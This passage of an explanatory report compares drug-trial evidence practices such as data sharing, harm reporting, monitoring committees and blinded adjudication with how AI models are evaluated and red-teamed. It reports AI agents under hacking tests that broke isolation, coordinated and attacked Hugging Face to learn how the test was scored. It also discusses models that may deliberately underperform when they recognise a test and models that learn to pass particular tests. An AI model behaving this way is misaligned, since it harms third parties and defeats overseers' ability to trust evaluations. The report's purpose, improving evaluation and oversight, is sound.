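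That is reassuring about published trials whose authors share their data. The other 20 could be less reliable, and so could trials in journals that don't ask for data. A company can also decline to put a trial on a data-sharing platform, and Siena and colleagues found that highly cited trials funded only by industry almost never had data available to others.

### Reading what an AI model did

The nearest equivalent of a patient's record in an AI test is a transcript, a log of what the model received, wrote and did during one attempt at a task. A model that scores 40% on a hacking test may have been unable to do the other tasks, or it may have refused them, run out of time or lost access to a tool it needed. Someone who reads the transcripts can often tell which. A high score can mislead too. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but nobody could have known from the score that the model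 had relied on its memory in one task.

Outsiders can also repeat a test on the same AI model, which they can't do with the participants in a drug trial. Much of the AI Security Institute's list of requirements for good evaluations concerns access to the model for such testing. The institute wants the version that the developer will release and a "helpful only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on particular tasks.

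The Institute also asks for regular discussions with the developer's own testers, who can explain which elicitation methods work best and share internal test results for the Institute to compare with its own. It does not list transcripts of those tests among the access it asks for. An evaluator with all this access could repeat the developer's work, but would still struggle to explain any differences between the two sets of results.

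Evaluators need time as much as they need access. The Institute says its automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report, while the most thorough work with human experts can take several weeks more. To deal with this, it has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but researchers don't yet know how similar the two models must be.

Evaluators also need to keep some information from developers. The Institute wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, since a developer that has the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Drug regulators don't have this problem, because disclosing a trial's endpoint does not change how a patient's heart responds to the drug. Inside the Institute, only named staff can see sensitive material, and each developer and pre-release test has a code name.

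Publishing every transcript would be reckless in some areas. A transcript of a model successfully planning a biological attack is useful evidence for an evaluator, but it might also help someone carry out an attack. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, suggests that developers leave the dangerous details out of their public reports and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. The public report then includes a statement from that third party.

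Having a third party confirm withheld details is a bit like telling doctors that a regulator has read the study report. It is better than asking them to trust the company, but its value depends on what the third party received and whether it could publish an unfavourable statement. STREAM covers how clearly developers report their tests, so an evaluator could truthfully confirm that the withheld details exist even if the test was poor. It would also be useful to make developers justify each omission separately, as the European court's rule does for drug companies.

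Outsiders have occasionally read the raw material from AI evaluations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

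A test score would have contained none of this, and even an honest summary from the developer might have left out the exchanges between agents if its staff had not thought to look for them. But METR was investigating a known incident, whereas the FDA receives patient-level data before it approves a drug, perhaps before anyone suspects a problem.

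## Why harms are underreported, and why a finding of no danger is hard to trust

Roche had good reason to make its Tamiflu trials sensitive. The drug shortens influenza by less than a day, and a small or badly run trial could easily have missed that benefit. A sponsor testing for harm has the opposite incentive. It hopes to find none, and a small, short or careless trial will usually find none whether or not the drug is safe, so harms can go unreported without anyone hiding a result.

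AI developers testing for dangerous capabilities are in the same position as drug sponsors testing for side effects. A weak test produces a low score, which lets the developer release the model with fewer safeguards. Medicine's record on side effects is therefore a closer precedent for these tests than its record on whether drugs work.

### How side effects drop out of the record

An adverse event is any harmful medical occurrence during a trial, even a broken arm, whether or not the treatment caused it. Doctors usually can't tell whether a pill made a particular patient dizzy, so they record every event and compare the groups afterwards.

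Sponsors choose the size of a trial to suit its primary endpoint, and serious side effects are usually much rarer than that endpoint. Suppose our heart pill doubles the risk of liver damage from 2 in 1,000 patients to 4 in 1,000. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would find a significant difference only about one time in nine. Raising that chance to the customary 80% would take nearly 12,000 patients per group, almost nine times as many as the sponsor needs to show that the pill prevents heart attacks. An eight-week trial will also miss any damage that takes a year to appear.

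Other events disappear during coding. A doctor describes what happened in ordinary words, and the sponsor's staff replace the description with a standard term so that they can count similar events together. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) explains how this can hide a common problem. If more than 10% of patients become agitated, but staff code some of them as agitated and others as anxious, nervous or overactive, each term may apply to fewer than 5% of patients. An article that lists only the events above 5% will then omit the problem.

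*Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies of Health Care* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) is the largest attempt to measure how much information on harms goes unpublished. It covers 28 studies that compared published with unpublished information on harms. Where researchers had compared both versions of the same trials, a median of 46% of the published versions contained information on adverse events, against 95% of the unpublished ones. In the 11 studies that counted the events themselves, the published versions omitted a median of 64% of them, with a range of 43% to 100%.

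Yet adding the missing data seldom overturned a conclusion. In 20 pooled analyses, including unpublished trials made the estimate of risk more precise 15 times, but it made a non-significant risk significant only three times and a significant risk non-significant once. Estimates for rare events have such wide intervals that new data rarely contradict them. Articles may also omit events from both groups in similar proportions, which leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged but makes it seem that far fewer people came to harm.

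Golder and colleagues acknowledge that the 64% may be too high, because researchers who find a large discrepancy are more likely to publish it. But reviewers who pool trials often lack the data needed to check. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 322 systematic reviews, 79% of which did not include full data on the main harm.

### Three heart attacks missing from a rofecoxib trial

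Merck's VIGOR trial compared its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older painkiller, naproxen, in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial's main purpose was to compare stomach and bowel problems, but the researchers also monitored heart problems. Their November 2000 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib, a risk 4.25 times that on naproxen (confidence interval 1.4 to 17.4).

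The article left out heart attacks in three more patients on rofecoxib. They happened in the month after the researchers stopped counting heart problems, while they were still counting stomach problems. The article did not mention this difference. No patient on naproxen had a heart attack that month.

Including these cases raises the risk ratio from 4.25 to 5.0. More importantly, the full data did not support the article's suggestion that the extra risk was confined to patients who already needed aspirin to protect their hearts.

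At least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. Merck told the FDA about them in August 2000, and the FDA posted a review with all 20 cases the following February, but the article remained uncorrected. In December 2005, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, published *Expression of Concern*, which warned readers about the missing cases. According to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Curfman also said that a Merck editor had deleted data on heart attacks and deaths from a draft two days before submission. Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after its cut-off date and did not materially change the article's conclusions.

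Even without those three cases, readers of the article could see a fourfold difference in heart attacks. Merck's defenders could attribute it to naproxen, which might protect the heart as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. A trial testing whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent growths in the bowel later found about twice the risk of heart attack and stroke on the drug as on placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004. The lack of a long placebo-controlled trial probably delayed the withdrawal more than the three missing cases did.

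### Two accounts of Study 329

Study 329 tested paroxetine and an older antidepressant, imipramine, against placebo in 275 adolescents with depression. The main phase lasted eight weeks. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the study. In 2001, Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated.

Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. On the main depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference was not significant and was well below the 4 points that the protocol treated as clinically meaningful. None of the four outcomes that Keller and colleagues had reported as significant was in the protocol.

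The efficacy figures were accurate, and the company's study report was enough to reanalyse them. But the totals for harms changed each time someone summarized the patients' records.

| | 2001 article | Company's study report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events on paroxetine (93 patients) | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Adverse events on placebo (87 patients) | 207 | 277 | 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
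| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, placebo | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Part of the gap arose because the article listed only events that affected at least 5% of patients. More of it arose because the company's dictionary classed most suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", which a reader could take to mean moodiness. This also happened outside Study 329. GSK's *Appendix VII*, a collection of case histories from its trials of paroxetine for conditions other than depression, includes a patient whose "suicidal gesture" received the same code.

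Keller and colleagues also combined psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system". This category contained 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Headaches and dizziness, which are common in any group of patients, made up 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, a ratio of about four to one.

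Keller and colleagues had discounted the harms because the differences were not statistically significant. Applying the interval formula used for the heart pill shows how much the lack of significance depended on the missing cases of suicidal behaviour. The published figures, 5 of 93 patients and 1 of 87, give a risk ratio of 4.7 with an interval of 0.6 to 39. The reanalysed figures give a ratio of 5.1 with an interval of 1.2 to 23. The ratio barely changed, but the interval no longer includes 1, so the difference is harder to dismiss as chance. These intervals are rough because there were so few cases, and Le Noury and colleagues chose not to test harms for significance because they knew of no valid way to interpret the results.

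Their own count also involved judgement. They acknowledge that other reasonable choices about coding and timing would give different numbers, and one of the two placebo cases was only a possible case. Two members of the team had worked for people suing GSK. However, the team coded events without knowing which drug the patient had taken and made their data available to others.

The reanalysis was also far from complete. GSK let the team see the original patient forms, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote viewer that displayed one page at a time. After roughly a thousand hours, they had checked the forms of 93 patients. The forms of the 31 who took paroxetine contained 159 adverse events, 23 of which were missing from the study report's listings.

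GSK maintained that the 2001 article reflected the honest views of its authors and was not misleading. But in 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal put its first warning on the article on 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports that a judge has since dismissed the suit.

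### Pooling trials to find a rare harm

When each trial is too small to reveal a harm, researchers can combine many of them. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski did this for rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug also made by GSK, and found more heart attacks among patients taking it. Most of the trials were designed to measure blood sugar and had recorded few or no heart attacks. Many had never appeared in a journal, but GSK had put summaries online after its settlement with New York over paroxetine.

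Critics objected to how Nissen and Wolski combined the trials. Their method left out trials in which nobody in either group had a heart attack, because the risk ratio would be zero divided by zero. Some methods that included these trials gave a smaller increase in risk that was not statistically significant. The original result was only narrowly significant, so the choice of method could decide whether the drug looked dangerous.

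The trials had also not checked heart attacks uniformly, and GSK's study of heart risks, RECORD, led to a further dispute over how it had counted heart attacks. Better counting afterward could not fully make up for trials that were not designed to look for the harm. In 2010 European regulators suspended sales of rosiglitazone, while the FDA restricted it and later lifted the restrictions.

### What no cases in 300 patients can rule out

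A trial of 300 patients may find no liver failure even if the true risk is above zero. A short calculation shows how high that risk could be.

Let $p$ be each patient's risk, and assume that the patients are independent. The probability that none of $n$ patients has the problem is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

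Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05) \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no cases in 300 patients, the upper bound is about 3/300, or 1%. With none in 1,000, it is 0.3%, so if a million people then took the drug, up to 3,000 could suffer liver failure. A sponsor would need to find no cases in about 30,000 patients to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

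The bound applies only to people like those in the trial. If the sponsor excluded everyone with poor liver function, finding no harm provides little information about the patients most likely to be harmed.

### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

Many harms also occur without the drug, so researchers have to compare the rates with and without it. Suppose 4 of 1,000 patients on our pill and 2 of 1,000 on placebo suffer liver damage. The risk ratio is 2, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 11. The sponsor could accurately report that it found no significant increase in liver damage, even though the data are also consistent with a tenfold increase.

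A significance test assumes no difference unless the data strongly contradict that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on a sponsor who claims that its drug works, but also on anyone who suspects that the drug causes harm, and a small trial makes it almost impossible to meet that burden for harm.

An *equivalence test* reverses the assumption. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between the groups, the test starts from the hypothesis that the difference is at least that large, and tries to reject it:

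$$H_0: |\Delta| \geq \delta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

The common method, called *two one-sided tests*, checks separately that $\Delta$ is below $\delta$ and above $-\delta$. At the 5% level, the drug passes if the 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between those limits.

Suppose the margin for liver damage is 5 extra cases per 1,000 patients. Our trial found 2 extra cases per 1,000, with a 90% interval from 2 fewer to 6 more. The ordinary test found no significant difference, but the trial fails the equivalence test because the interval extends past 5, so the trial was too small to tell. If a trial ten times as large found the same rates, the interval would run from 0.7 to 3.3 extra cases per 1,000. The difference would be statistically significant, but researchers could conclude that it was smaller than the margin.

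A small trial makes it easier to report no significant difference but harder to demonstrate equivalence, so a sponsor that wants to call its drug safe has a reason to pay for a larger one. For safety, researchers often need to rule out only an increase in harm above a set margin, which makes the test a non-inferiority test like those for antipsychotics. The antipsychotic trials show the method's main weakness, which is that a sponsor that chooses its own margin can choose a generous one. After the rosiglitazone dispute, the FDA set the margin itself, asking makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out any increase in heart risk above a specified size.

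### How many people an uplift study needs

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply this reasoning to uplift studies of AI models and measure the result as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

If nobody succeeds without the model and someone succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model had made a new kind of attacker possible.

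They argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so researchers should reverse some habits of ordinary behavioural science. They say a study should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. For our heart pill, raising power from 80% to 95% would mean enrolling about 2,250 patients per group instead of 1,360.

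Suppose 1 of 50 people completes a task without a model and 5 of 50 complete it with one. The uplift is fivefold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 41, so the researchers would report no significant effect. If the true success rates were 2% and 10%, a study would need around 220 people in each group to have a 95% chance of finding a significant effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers who find no significant uplift to run an equivalence test before claiming that a model is safe. The study above would fail this test even if the model appeared to give no help. If 1 person in each group of 50 succeeded, the measured uplift would be 1, but the 90% interval would run from 0.1 to 10, so the study could not rule out a fivefold increase.

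Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, unlike the usual practice in drug trials. The Bonferroni correction guards against positive results that arise by chance, but in a danger test such a result is only a false alarm, and a stricter test is more likely to miss a real danger. With lenient corrections, a developer that runs many tests will get frequent false alarms, which its staff may learn to ignore. They also ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected p-values, which at least lets outsiders see when the correction made a warning disappear.

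### What a clean red-team result is worth

Red-teaming means attacking a model, usually with prompts meant to produce a harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much we can conclude when every attack fails. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 prompts. If all of them fail, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

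Whether a test with no harmful answers is reassuring depends on how rare the harm is. The table shows the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful answers will produce none during the test.

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
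| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean result on AdvBench is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, so Kaur does not conclude that red-teaming is worthless. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 will almost always pass the test, and that rate may be far too high for a catastrophic harm.

The same calculation shows how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either $p_u$, which is unacceptable, or half that, $p_s$, which is acceptable. After $n$ clean prompts, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by

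$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100, someone who initially put the chance of danger at 50% would lower it to about 7%. With an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, they would lower it only to about 44%.

Kaur decides how much evidence is enough by weighing the harm of releasing an unsafe model against the harm of delaying a safe one. If the first is 100 times as bad, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe have to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts without a failure when the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100, but about 92,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

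These figures are correct only if each prompt is an independent trial, and test prompts often aren't. Writers produce many of them by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. If the prompts come in groups of 25, with even a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, then 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

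Developers do not always make clear what they counted, either. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to Claude 2, an early model, had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters most to them is missing. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one result for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

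A harm rate also depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Unlike patients taking a drug, attackers look for the inputs most likely to cause harm, and they can try repeatedly. A test with no successful attacks in 300 attempts can't quite rule out a 1% success rate. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Kaur's exact percentages depend on assumed harm rates, because developers have published few real ones. For the most serious capabilities, the rate may be the wrong thing to measure, because the question is whether the model can do something at all. No number of failures can rule out a capability that a single reproducible success would prove. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a browser, and the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day.

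Testers can use a *positive control* to check whether their method would have caught a dangerous model. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also runs a sample known to contain the virus, and it distrusts its other negative results if that sample comes back negative. An AI developer can likewise run its test on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. Getting the same reduction from a fixed list of prompts with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,400 prompts. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, a failure would not change the odds.

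Without a positive control (a reference model known to be dangerous), a finding of no danger could mean either that the new model is safe or that the test is weak. Even with one, the result can still mislead if the new model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, while the reference model does not. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

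## Data monitoring committees and blinded judgement of results

Registers, study reports and reanalyses mostly help after a trial has ended. During the trial, a sponsor can hand some decisions to people with less reason to favour its product. A data monitoring committee sees the results as they accumulate and advises whether the trial should continue. An adjudication committee decides which patients really had an event such as a heart attack, without knowing which treatment they received.

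### A committee that sees the results first

Blinding can also hide a drug's harms. If our heart pill were killing patients, their doctors might not notice, because they don't know who is taking it. Only someone who compares the two groups during the trial would see the harm in time. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that a monitoring committee or another independent group make this comparison.

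The sponsor appoints the committee, usually a few doctors and at least one statistician, and normally pays them. It agrees a charter with them before the trial or early in it. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* lists the usual contents, including who the members are, how often they meet, how many must attend and what their reports look like.

A statistician with no other role in the trial uses the list of treatment assignments to prepare tables comparing the groups. The sponsor's staff may attend the open part of each meeting, which covers matters such as slow recruitment and missing data. They then leave, and the committee looks at the comparison in a closed session. Afterwards the sponsor normally hears only whether the committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee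 in clinical trials* (2024) notes that the FDA wants separate minutes for the two sessions and can ask for them once the trial is over.

The secrecy protects the trial from its sponsor. A company that knew its pill was doing badly on heart attacks could switch to another endpoint mid-trial and truthfully say it had done so before the data were unblinded.

The committee can only advise the sponsor, but a sponsor would find it hard to ignore advice to stop. For example, Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug for raising "good" cholesterol, in a trial of about 15,000 patients. In December 2006, the monitoring committee saw that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. It recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug.

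Such committees date from the early 1960s, but companies began to use them widely only in the 1990s. The FDA's current advice is its 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*. The 2024 document is a proposed replacement that the FDA still listed as a draft in July 2026. Neither document is binding. American rules require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, although the draft strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. The draft also warns that a short trial may end before a committee can usefully meet.

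### Why early looks need a stricter threshold

A committee that checks the results repeatedly has several chances to be fooled by luck. Suppose our pill does nothing and the committee looks five times, after each fifth of the patients has finished. Let $X_i$ be the result from the $i$-th batch of patients alone, as a z-score. The z-score for all the data up to look $k$ is

$$Z_k = \frac{X_1 + X_2 + \cdots + X_k}{\sqrt{k}}$$

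If the committee stops the trial and declares a difference as soon as $Z_k$ passes 1.96 in either direction, the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as the data come in. For five looks, the trial stops only if

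$$|Z_k| \geq 2.04\sqrt{\frac{5}{k}}$$

The constant 2.04 brings the total chance of a false positive, over all five looks, back to 5%.

| Look | Patients per group | z-score needed | p-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

In our trial, the boundary requires the pill group to have had about 25 fewer heart attacks than the other group, whenever the committee looks. The trial can therefore stop early only if the pill already has the lead it would need at the end.

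Suppose that at the second look 40 patients on placebo and 24 on the pill have had heart attacks. The p-value is about 0.04, so an unwary committee would stop the trial and the company would announce that its pill cuts heart attacks by 40%. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, a difference of 16 is too small to stop, so the trial continues. It ends with 100 heart attacks on placebo and 70 on the pill, a difference large enough to meet the rule's final threshold, but the reduction is now 30%. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, because they stop when the drug happens to be doing well.

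Committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit, because waiting for near certainty that a drug kills would lead to more deaths and not just a delay.

AI developers also take repeated looks at their results. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models describes running the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suspects an unwritten stopping rule, in which the developer keeps training until a snapshot passes enough tests and then releases it. If a badly behaved snapshot had a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the developer tested ten unrelated ones, at least one would pass about 65% of the time. Snapshots of one model resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. A stricter threshold would not fully solve the problem, because training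 a model in response to its scores may teach it to pass those particular tests.

### Who decides what counts as a heart attack

A heart attack is harder to count than a death, because the doctor has to weigh chest pain, blood tests and a heart tracing that may not agree. If the doctor knows that the patient is taking a drug suspected of harming the heart, that knowledge may influence the diagnosis or prompt an extra test, even if the doctor intends no bias.

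In a trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis (Noseworthy and colleagues, 1994), some neurologists knew what each patient was receiving and others did not. The neurologists who knew gave scores that showed a benefit from one treatment, but the blinded neurologists examined the same patients and found none. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. Most of the outcomes required a good deal of judgement to assess.

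In endpoint adjudication, hospitals send their records of each suspected event to a central committee, which applies one definition to every case without knowing which treatment the patient received. The sponsor usually appoints and pays these reviewers as well. They can remove false cases, which would otherwise dilute a real effect. If doctors wrongly recorded 20 extra heart attacks in each group of our trial, the totals would rise from 70 and 100 to 90 and 120, and the risk ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.75.

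But the committee can judge only the cases it receives. If doctors who knew which treatment each patient was getting left out a tenth of the heart attacks among patients on the pill, the ratio would fall to 0.63, and the committee could not correct the error however carefully it judged the remaining cases.

### RECORD and PLATO

This was the main dispute over RECORD, GSK's study of the heart risks of its diabetes drug rosiglitazone. RECORD compared rosiglitazone with standard drugs in 4,447 people. It was open-label, so patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, but a blinded committee judged the events. The published result was almost even, with 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on standard drugs hospitalised or dying because of heart and circulatory problems.

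Thomas Marciniak, a reviewer at the FDA, went through a sample of the patients' case files in 2010. He found apparent heart problems that had never reached the committee and concluded that the mistakes in handling cases mostly favoured rosiglitazone. The FDA then required GSK to pay for a fresh adjudication, in which the Duke Clinical Research Institute searched for missed events and judged all the cases again. For heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined, the ratio of risks was 0.95, compared with 0.93 in the original data, and both confidence intervals included 1.

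So the adjudication that Marciniak criticised does not seem to have changed the overall result. But Duke's reviewers had only the hospitals' records to work from. If a doctor who knew that a patient was on rosiglitazone had asked fewer questions about chest pain, any symptoms the doctor missed would be absent from those records.

PLATO raised the opposite suspicion, that the adjudication committee had produced the benefit. AstraZeneca's double-blind trial compared its anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with an older one, clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with heart attacks or threatened heart attacks. The committee counted 504 patients on ticagrelor and 593 on clopidogrel who had a heart attack during the trial. The gap was smaller in the reports from the patients' own doctors. Critics, notably the researcher Victor Serebruany, calculated that adjudication had added about 45 patients to the clopidogrel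 total and none to ticagrelor's.

The trial's investigators replied in a 2014 article that ticagrelor had also done better by the doctors' count, though by a smaller margin. The US Justice Department closed its own inquiry into the trial that year without taking action. Peter Doshi's investigation for the *BMJ*, *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (2024), reopened the argument.

A lopsided correction can occur without bias. If clopidogrel really allowed more heart attacks, a committee searching for missed ones would find more of them in that group. The imbalance would be strong evidence of bias only if the reviewers could tell who was taking which drug. Ticagrelor often causes breathlessness, so a patient's file might have contained a clue, but that doesn't show that any reviewer used it. Outsiders could learn more from the patient-level data and the reviewers' original decisions.

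Neither case is typical. A 2016 Cochrane review by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues compared the two ways of counting in 47 trials with about 275,000 patients. On average, adjudication did not change the estimated benefits of new treatments (the ratio of the two results was 1.00, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.04). They should have shrunk if adjudication had removed bias in favour of those treatments. This makes sense for double-blind trials, where the local doctors are already blinded and have no treatment to favour. Adjudication is expensive, and in such trials it may add little. The studies of unblinded assessors suggest that blinded judgement is much more useful when the people recording events know the treatment, though RECORD shows that whoever decides which cases to send for adjudication must be blinded too.

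### Hiding the model from the grader

Testing can show whether an attack on a browser works, but someone has to judge whether a long answer about growing a virus would really help an attacker, and increasingly another AI model does this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) adapted blinding from clinical trials for this kind of grading. The study tested six models on four sets of safety questions, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools, check its work or split a task into parts. The questions covered topics such as social bias and flattery, not dangerous capabilities.

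Blinding was unnecessary for about 81% of the 60,112 responses, because a program compared each multiple-choice answer with a key. The other 19% came from a test of whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged these responses after a cleaning step removed signs of which model or scaffold had produced each one.

A model's style can still identify its answers after its name is removed. Earlier research has found that AI judges can favour their own answers, and one of the six models under test came from the same Gemini family as the judge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored a sample as a check, but it was also under test and had built most of the testing software. Gringras acknowledges the problem and wants an independent team to repeat the study with software built by a different model. Blinded human graders would be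 a stronger check than a second AI judge.

A blinded grader can still apply a bad rule. Identifying refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the five exploratory findings in Gringras's study. In a side experiment, a bug in the code that extracted answers produced a false gap of 48 percentage points. Gringras caught it by reading the raw responses alongside their scores.

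### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive proposed an arrangement closer to a standing committee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

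A monitoring committee's charter would set out who appoints its members, what they see and what they can do. Enough is public about the terms of two of the new arrangements to compare them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first, which began in October. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave, describes the second, a six-week project due to start in early December.

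| | Drug trial committee | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Sponsor | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person |
| Who pays | Sponsor | Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What they see | Results by treatment group | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records |
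| What they can publish | Normally nothing during the trial | Findings, after narrow redactions | Findings on released models only, after redactions |
| Power to stop anything | None; recommends | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction. The six METR staff may not share what they learn with colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

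OpenAI's version is narrower than Altman's pledge. It signed agreements with four organisations in November, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people for four months and a right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property and will choose which staff Apollo may speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the partners are credible and the work valuable, but agrees that the arrangement does not meet the pledge.

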